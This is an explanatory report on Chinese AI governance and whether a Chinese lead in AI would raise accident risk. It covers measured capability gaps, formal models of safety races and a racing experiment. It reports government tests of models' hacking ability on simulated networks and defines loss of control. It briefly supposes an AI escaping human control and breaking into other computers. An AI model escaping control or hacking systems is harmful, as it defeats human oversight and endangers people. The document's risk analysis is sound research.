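# Chinese governance of AI risk, and whether a Chinese lead in AI would reduce or increase the risk of accidents

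## The question, the terms and where Chinese AI stands

Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the Chinese state governs them through its own laws, technical standards and political priorities. American companies still lead, but only by months, so governments have a practical reason to ask what would happen if a Chinese developer overtook them. One part of that question is whether a Chinese lead would make AI accidents, meaning serious harm that nobody intended, less or more likely.

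Some people expect a Chinese lead in AI to reduce the risk of accidents. The Chinese Communist Party wants AI to stay under firm control, its regulators already decide which AI services may launch, and it can pressure companies in ways that an American government cannot. On this view, the state would be both able and inclined to restrain a Chinese developer that took the lead.

Others expect more accidents under the same government. The American analysts Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley have argued, from China's record in other industries, that officials and managers who fear punishment for bad news tend to hide it, and that a government that wants fast growth promotes the people who deliver it. They argue that small failures then go unreported, nobody corrects their causes, and danger builds up until an accident is too large to conceal.

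### Accidents, misuse and the word anquan

Accident risk is the chance that an AI system causes serious harm that nobody intended. It would be an accident, for example, if an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) wiped a hospital's records because it misread an instruction. If a criminal told the agent to wipe them, that would be misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm. The most serious form of accident is loss of control (失控, *shikong*), in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a system. The distinction between accidents and misuse matters for policy because a remedy for one may not help with the other. Requiring users to register under their real names, for instance, deters criminals but does not stop a model from causing harm that nobody intended.

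The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning protection against accidents, and security, meaning protection against attackers and political threats. It is used for both food safety and national security. A Chinese rule on AI *anquan* may deal with a model that fails, thieves who copy it or a chatbot that criticises the Party, and an English translator has to pick one word for all of these. The number of times "AI safety" appears in translated policy documents is therefore weak evidence of how much attention they give to accidents. To judge that, a reader has to check which harms a text names and what it requires anyone to do about them.

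The Chinese word for "controllable" (可控, *kekong*) also has several meanings. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, that the word has appeared in Chinese AI policy for years. It can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. *Shikong* ("loss of control") is narrower, which is why Xi Jinping's use of it about AI in a July 2026 speech drew attention.

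### What a Chinese lead could mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A lead is the gap, in capability or in months, between the most advanced developer and the next. "Chinese leadership" could mean that a single Chinese company is ahead of everyone else, that several Chinese companies have passed the Americans and are still racing one another, or that a project directed by the Chinese state is ahead.

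The current industry suggests that several companies would share a Chinese lead. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts the American frontier, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete, with China, where dozens of companies build competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the field in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, a model that reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by the end of the month. Gul thinks there may never be one Chinese company that beats the American leaders on every measure, but different companies may each beat them in a different area, as ByteDance has done in AI video.

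If he is right, a national lead would give Chinese companies less room for caution than the phrase suggests. A company that paused for safety tests would lose ground to Chinese competitors, regardless of what American companies were doing. Regulators would also have dozens of developers to watch, some of them unknown a year earlier. A single dominant company would be easier to supervise and would have more time for safety tests. In a state-directed project, leaders could order the work to stop, but the developers and their overseers would belong to the same hierarchy, and outsiders would see very little of what either did.

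The size of a lead also matters. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI finds that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so a lead as long as GPT-4's would now be worth about 14 points and one as long as o1's between three and four. A developer that leads by a year can spend months on testing and still release first, but if it led by only three months, it would lose first place by running the same tests.

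### Four links between a lead and an accident

For the state to prevent an accident, its leaders have to want to do so enough to accept slower growth or lose some ground to the United States. They also need the power to stop a system. Stopping a system is hardest with internal deployment, where a developer uses a model itself without releasing it, and open-weight release, where anyone can download the trained model, change it and run it. Finally, leaders need information while there is still time to act, so somebody close to the system has to notice a problem and report it.

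These three work only in combination. A government that fears accidents and can halt any company will still act too late if nobody tells it that a model has misbehaved. The optimistic answer relies on the government's will and power, and the pessimistic one on its lack of information, so both could be right about those factors.

The remaining link is how careful the developers themselves are, because their engineers can prevent or cause an accident before any official could step in. Relevant evidence includes the tests a company runs, whether it has ever held a model back, and whether it has a frontier safety policy, which commits it in advance to specified safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability.

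Four Chinese bodies recur in the evidence on all this:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of public AI services and runs registration, the filing and security assessment that a service must pass before launch.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both promotes industry and regulates it.
- TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes most Chinese AI safety standards.
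- CAICT, a research academy under MIIT, tests AI models and advises on policy.

### The gap in late 2026

A Chinese lead in AI is still hypothetical. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index was American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 vary considerably. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that in June David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Much of the variation comes from the choice of test.

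The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends on the test, as the GLM series shows. Its developer, Z.ai, was founded in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI and in January 2026 became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public. It released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed the model's coding ability between that of two recent American models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, then ran its own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a public set of competition mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent, both so close to the maximum that the test can barely distinguish the models. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored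 41.7, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. CAISI found the same pattern with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, which was roughly level with American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected but behind them on a set CAISI had fixed in advance. Private tests are the better guide because developers cannot train towards questions they have not seen.

Testers convert a model's scores into a lag in months by finding an older American model at the same level and counting the time between the two release dates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, graded from beginner to expert. It also had the models attack simulated company networks, including "The Last Ones", which requires a 32-step attack that would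 take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Chinese model | Test | American model at a similar level | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
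| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |

AISI estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on "The Last Ones" than the table might suggest, scoring below an American model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier for hacking even when it was released. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks, and it warns against applying the estimate to other abilities.

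It also left open whether Chinese developers would soon repeat the jumps in hacking ability that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Those jumps were among the largest the institute had recorded, and the matches in the table were older. A partial answer came in July 2026 with Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding, the building of what users see on a website. But in a joint evaluation of its hacking ability, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that it got to step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but well short of the 28.5 steps that the best American models managed. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3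 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. These results were preliminary and came from a small set of tests, but the differences are large.

Hacking scores are mainly relevant to misuse, but they also matter for accidents, because a system that had escaped human control could do more damage and would be harder to shut down if it could break into other computers. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, though the network had no defenders.

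The broadest measure for 2026 compares open-weight models with closed ones, whichever country they come from. Since Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, it roughly indicates how far China is behind the United States. In May Epoch AI put the gap at four months, or 8 index points, on average since January. These figures seem inconsistent, because at 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. This is probably because progress comes in jumps. When an American company releases a much stronger model, the gap in points widens immediately, but the gap in months grows gradually until a Chinese model catches up. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Chinese models rarely get exactly the same score as an American one, so matching them to the next model up makes the lag look too short and matching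 them to the next one down makes it look too long. He prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' results and measure the gap between the lines. Despite these difficulties, four to seven months is a reasonable estimate for mid-2026, with the longer end more plausible for long, difficult tasks.

Developers in both countries have released newer models since then. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August but withheld its weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranked it eighth for general ability among 181 models in its class. GLM-5.4 followed on 23 November. These comparisons cover only released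 models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have much better unreleased models. American companies also have unreleased models.

There are signs that Chinese AI progress slowed in the autumn. Z.ai planned to release a far larger model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, according to people familiar with the matter in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A new American rule, in force since 19 November, also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major models to stretch to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

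What today's gap can predict depends partly on where Chinese capability comes from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide it into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. They ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. The same division applies to a Chinese lead. Distillation helps a developer catch up but offers much less to one that has already overtaken the models it learns from, so a Chinese company could stay four months behind for years without being able to take the lead. The homegrown part is growing, however. Gul reports that Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips.

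## Formal models of AI races and what they say about a leader's safety

No Chinese developer has yet led the world in AI, so nobody has seen how one would behave in that position. Economists and political scientists have used formal models to study how a lead affects any developer's incentives. These models are simplified mathematical games in which each competitor decides how much safety to give up for speed. A model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, for example that a competitor with a long lead can be more cautious than one with a short lead. It can't show that the assumptions fit Chinese developers, and none of these models uses Chinese data.

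### How a lead pays for safety

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

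A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability and that the top team leads the second by Δ. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but each precaution lowers its score and makes it easier to overtake. To beat a leader whose safety is s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI succeeds with probability s. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the two payoffs are equal:

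s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With enmity (e) at 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2 and leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.8 leaves a 20 percent chance. Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster to 60 percent for the smaller lead and to zero for the larger one.

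This is the simplest form of the argument that a wide lead leaves room for caution. Going from no precautions to complete safety lowers capability by one unit, so at full enmity Δ is the fraction of the way to complete safety that a leader can go without losing first place. If complete safety took a year of extra work and the leader was three months ahead, Δ would be 0.25 and the chance of disaster would be 75 percent. The year is only an illustration, since nobody knows how long complete safety would take, but three months is about as long as any lead has lasted since GPT-4's.

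Δ measures the gap between the first and second teams, which may be from the same country. If two Chinese companies were level with each other and a year ahead of every American one, Δ would be zero regardless of the size of China's lead, and neither company could take any precautions without falling behind the other.

### What competitors know about each other

The result changes in a second version of the model, where each team knows only its own capability and so cannot base its safety level on the gap. With two teams and e at 1, a team's best choice is a safety level equal to half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.9 then chooses a safety level of 0.45 and, if it wins, has a 55 percent chance of causing a disaster, regardless of its rival's capability. If it could see that capability, it would choose less safety against a rival at 0.7, raising the chance to 80 percent, and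 more safety against a rival at 0.1, lowering the chance to 20 percent.

In a third version, the teams do not know even their own capability, perhaps because nobody knows which line of research will work. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s, so the expected gain is εes/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and would then face the extra risk ε. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en).

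Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the average chance of disaster in each version, from which the following figures come.

| Number of teams, enmity e and range of capability μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
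| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The last column of the first row is easy to check. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is one third, so the leader's average safety is one third and the average chance of disaster is two thirds. A larger μ means ability counts for more and cutting corners for less, which makes every version safer. Ignorance is always the safest state in this model. Whether openness is better than secrecy depends on enmity and how much ability matters.

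One assumption behind these figures is that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes luck by adding a number m for how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small advantage in performance improves the odds of winning. In a race between two states, one that scores 0.2 higher than the other wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and 88 percent when m is 10. The original model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

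More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a corner is more likely to bring victory. When capabilities are revealed, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example with e at 0.9, in which openness is safer than secrecy until m reaches about 6, and secrecy is safer beyond that. They illustrate a close race in the open with the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The American government had given its own satellite programme low priority, but it reversed course and launched a satellite within four months.

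In an earlier draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) suggest that an AI race would be highly decisive if developers could reach transformative AI by running known methods on more computing power. If developers still had to search for new ideas, luck would matter more and they would have less reason to cut corners on safety. A race for computing power would therefore be more dangerous, whichever country led.

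### When the follower is the greater danger

In these models, a team that is far behind tends to give up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when it would gamble instead. Two states learn about a new technology in three steps, and each has a fixed chance of moving up a step in each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version carries the most risk until the state reaches the third step, when the risk disappears. Waiting is safe in itself but gives the rival time.

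The follower's choice depends on enmity and on how well its less advanced technology works. If either is low, the follower waits, and the danger rises only if it catches up. If both are high, the follower deploys early because it is otherwise unlikely to win. The leader may then take more risk too, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. Here the total risk falls if the follower catches up, because it can then get the same performance from technology it understands better.

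If a Chinese developer took the lead, the follower would be the United States, which has capable companies and a government that regards China as its main rival. That is close to the dangerous combination, so a modest Chinese lead could increase the risk of an accident in America even if the Chinese developer behaved well. The same reasoning applies to Chinese developers today, while they are behind. Stafford and colleagues use the two countries as an example, with autonomous weapons as the technology. They suggest that third countries might reduce the risk by helping the follower catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the follower gives up, but they think reducing enmity may work better than either.

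The model also gives a reason to be careful about sharing safety research. In one worked case with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent the follower holds back, and above 20 percent both do. A safety advance that cut this risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start deploying versions they had previously held back. When enmity is high, states are more likely to be deploying their riskiest versions already, so safer technology is more likely to reduce the total risk. This favours the United States and China sharing safety knowledge while relations are bad, provided the improvement in safety is large.

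Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and follower is within certain limits.

### One developer's restraint and a rule for all

These models all treat safety as a choice about how carefully to build or use a system. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, looks instead at how fast developers move. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Faster research shortens the period and improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize,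 but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs.

Each lab gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only a third of the danger that speed adds. In Gan's main case, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the accumulated hazard by at least 0.083. Three labs deciding together would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025, about one thirty-third as much. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize. Labs that decide together have no reason to compete for it, because one of the three will win it however fast they all go.

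Racing labs get through the period in 18 months. Under a common rule they take 69 months.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the others | 57% |
| The same limit binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |
| Two labs race instead of three | 11% | 53% |

A limit that only one lab adopts achieves 27 percent of what the same limit achieves when it binds every lab. A single cautious company leading the Chinese industry would face the same problem unless the state held its competitors to the same pace.

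Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are inputs rather than findings. Gan's own assumptions include that computing power doubles every six months, that labs spend 5 percent of it on safety and that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value. Gan then sets the strength of competition so that racing labs choose to spend exactly 50 percent on research. The results depend on these inputs. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 percent, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent. If a race takes 36 months, the common rule stretches the period to 84 months. If the starting chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, no strength of competition reproduces the assumed race. The conclusion that a common rule works better than one lab's restraint is more believable than any of the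 numbers.

Gan applies the model to the main recent American attempt at self-regulation, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The American president signed it on 29 September 2026 with the chief executives of the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. The companies promised to monitor their models internally, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit speed. Each lab still gains as much by speeding up as it did before, so in the model the accord does not slow the race.

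The accord could still reduce the danger by getting labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall no further because the labs would also race harder, using 75 percent of their computing power for research instead of 50. With the same share for safety and a common limit on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent. This matters when comparing a Chinese lead with an American one, because the American companies now in front have no common speed limit either.

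In Gan's model, labs choose a speed at the start and keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when this risk is low, racing and restraint are both equilibria when it is intermediate, and racing is no longer an equilibrium when it is high. Under restraint, the leader gets ahead of safety knowledge by a chosen distance, then pauses until either that knowledge or its rival catches up.

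In this model, the leader pauses because it fears the disaster, no matter how long its lead is. The two firms know how large the risk is, but real developers and governments have to act on what they believe about it. A leader convinced that accidents were unlikely would race, whether it was Chinese or American. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies, but they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

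### How long a leader could pause

Suppose that a Chinese leader did decide to stop. In a companion paper, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how long a halted leader stays in front. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and the second source dries up as the gap closes. If its own research proceeds at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch up is:

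T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u)

Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and u is the ratio of the follower's progress by learning to its progress by its own research when the leader stops. In the main case, which also lets research speed up over time, the follower is six months behind and initially makes 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader. It needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader can pause for twice as long as its lead. The six and 12 months are again inputs from the AI Futures Project, and the 81 percent is calculated from them.

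The result depends heavily on who is following. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. A Chinese leader would therefore probably be in a weaker position than an American one. Chinese companies today have limited access to advanced chips and get part of their progress from distillation, so they would slow down if the Americans stopped. American companies depend less on distillation and have better access to chips, so they could overtake a paused Chinese leader sooner.

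A pause by both countries avoids this problem, but it needs monitoring. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less time to catch up. In Gan's example, the time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 after two years. The other country must discover the cheating within that time, so monitoring must intensify, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. These dates are illustrative, because the values that the two governments place on survival and strategic control are assumptions.

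### Where Chinese governance would enter

A law that required certain precautions before release would set a minimum for s. Armstrong and colleagues do not include such a minimum, but their rules are enough to work out its effect. When e is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 percent without a minimum. If the law sets a minimum of 0.3 for both teams, the second team cannot go below 0.3, so the leader can add its lead on top and choose 0.5. The chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. If the law binds only the leader, the second team drops to just under 0.1 and overtakes it, and the chance rises to 90 percent. In this model, the second team overtakes the leader whenever a minimum binds the leader alone and is higher than the safety level it would have chosen.

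Chinese law can bind every developer in China but not American companies in the United States. A legal minimum for safety would therefore do most good if the leader's closest rival was also Chinese, and could backfire if that rival was American and only slightly behind. A leader far ahead of the Americans could comply and stay in front. Gan reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly limit on the leader's risk makes the leader safer but raises the risk for the world, because it slows the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

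The state could also reduce the number of rivals by merging teams or by giving one of them most of the chips. In Gan's main case, going from three labs to two cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. A merger between the two leading Chinese companies would also help if the next company was far behind, because Δ would then be the gap to that company.

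A government can raise or lower enmity. If the Chinese state guaranteed the runner-up a share of the winner's technology, Chinese companies would have less to lose from coming second, and e would fall. If it told them that losing to the United States would be a national disaster, e would move towards 1, at least in the race between the two countries. It could do both at once, which would make the domestic race safer and the international one more dangerous.

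The effect of controlling information is the hardest to predict. Secrecy can reduce risk-taking in a close and decisive race, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, but it can also lead a follower to take risks it would avoid if it knew how far behind it was. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that breaks a pause can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This finding counts against a secret state project and long periods of internal deployment.

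In Gan's model, if every lab published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Chinese companies release many of their models with open weights, but this falls well short of full, immediate publication, because a company can keep a model to itself for months before releasing it and need not publish the research behind it. The model also leaves out the help that publication gives to foreign rivals.

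None of these models makes the leader's nationality matter in itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest, in an extension on types of government. They assume that autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, citing evidence that democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. Under this assumption, races that involve autocracies are more dangerous, partly because a democracy reduces its own safety in response to a less cautious rival. If Chinese leaders instead feared AI accidents more than American leaders did, the same model would imply that a Chinese lead was safer.

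### How well the assumptions hold

All the arguments about leads assume that safety work slows a developer down. Some precautions slow it very little or even help it compete, since customers prefer a model that reliably does what they ask. A developer has reason to take these even in a close race. Emery and colleagues cite earlier work in which competitors choose more safety when the trade-off with performance is milder at first. Other checks take time without preventing accidents. If a Chinese company spends a month making sure that its chatbot gives acceptable answers about politics, it uses up a month of its lead and its model is no less likely to escape control. The formal models represent safety as a single quantity, whereas *anquan* covers both precautions against accidents and political checks like this one.

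The original model also assumes that only the winner can cause the disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this extreme, because a losing team's AI could also do serious harm. When they let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, the race becomes more dangerous, because the loser is likely to be less careful and each state has less reason to take precautions when part of the benefit goes to its rival.

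In Gan's companion paper, a two-year pause by both countries reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent if all danger ends when the first country finishes. If the second country remains dangerous until it finishes too, the chance is 79 percent, about the same as with no pause. The 7 percent figure requires something like a leader that uses its AI to protect everyone from the follower's AI. Without that protection, a careful China in the lead would remove only its own part of the risk.

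A leader can use its lead for caution only if it knows it has one. Estimates of the current American lead vary widely, and outsiders cannot test unreleased models. Real developers are therefore often like the teams in the version of the race model where each team knows only its own capability. In that version, even a very long lead adds no safety.

Such uncertainty helped drive the early missile race. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme in the late 1950s and that the American air force believed them. The United States rushed to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

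## Experiments and simulation games on AI races

In the formal models, each competitor works out the best safety level for its position, and a wide lead can let the leader be more cautious. Real people may not calculate like this. To study how people behave in races, researchers have paid volunteers to play a simple game and asked groups to act out a contest between the American and Chinese governments and their AI companies.

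### A race between paired volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online and paired them. Each played a company in a race for "technological supremacy", and the instructions did not mention AI. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average game would last nine.

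Unsafe also paid better in each round. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. These sums were small compared with the prize of 100 units, worth £2, for the player who had taken the most steps by the end. Tied players shared the prize.

Choosing Unsafe risked a setback, which wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent that was fixed throughout the game. If the maximum was 60 percent, a player who won after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Tied players also faced this risk, but losers did not.

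Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. Instead, from the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choices between gambles did not predict Unsafe choices.

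In the version with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which was added later, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than in the other two versions. Players therefore responded to danger, but only weakly. Even in the most dangerous version, they chose Unsafe more often than Safe. Two players who always chose Safe would have earned an average of 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would have earned an average of 61 each if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent.

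The rules make it tempting to choose Unsafe. Against an opponent who always chooses Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once, choose Safe from then on, and win by half a step with very little risk.

The other findings are exploratory because the researchers looked for patterns after the predictions had failed. These findings are therefore more likely to be due to chance than a successful prediction would be. The researchers analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people, of whom 44 percent were South African and 11 percent Polish. The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. In the fullest analysis, if a player would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe, an opponent's Unsafe choice in the previous round raised that chance to 65 percent (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002).

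Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, with some riskier than others throughout, rather than copying. The preregistered analysis, which allows for such differences, gives a coefficient of only 0.282 (p = 0.057).

### What a lead did to the players

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that being ahead reduces Unsafe choices and falling behind increases them. Their full results support this only for rounds that followed a Safe choice by both players. There, one extra step of lead would lower a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to 43 percent (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). If the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113).

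The effect of a lead also depended on what the leader had just done. If the leader chose Unsafe in the previous round, the interaction between that choice and the size of the lead (0.466) is added to −0.296, for a total of 0.170. Adding up all the relevant terms gives the following net effects.

| Leader's previous choice | Opponent's previous choice | Net effect of one more step of lead | An even chance of choosing Unsafe becomes |
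|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

The last three rows combine several uncertain estimates, so they are weak evidence that a lead makes a risk-taker more reckless, but they give no sign that it makes one more careful. In a simpler analysis that averages over all four situations, the effect is small and positive (0.065) but indistinguishable from zero. Players chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time overall, so both chose Safe in only a minority of rounds.

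This is partly because the rules give both players the same number of rounds, so a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent. Every leader in the experiment had therefore taken more risks than the player behind. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a lead comes from greater capability, and the leader can use it to take more safety precautions.

The experiment is little help in predicting what a Chinese company would do after overtaking its American rivals because it had better engineers. The results also give no reason to expect that a Chinese company that got ahead by skipping safety tests would start running them once it was in front.

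To interpret the results, the researchers simulated a population in which players tend to imitate successful strategies. When the maximum risk is 10 percent, the strategy of always choosing Unsafe spreads. At 60 percent, the most successful strategy is to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 percent it is to start with Safe and then copy. The result at 90 percent is partly due to a peculiarity of the game. Against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe stays half a step behind and lets the opponent take all the risk of a setback, whereas a serious AI accident might also harm the developer in second place.

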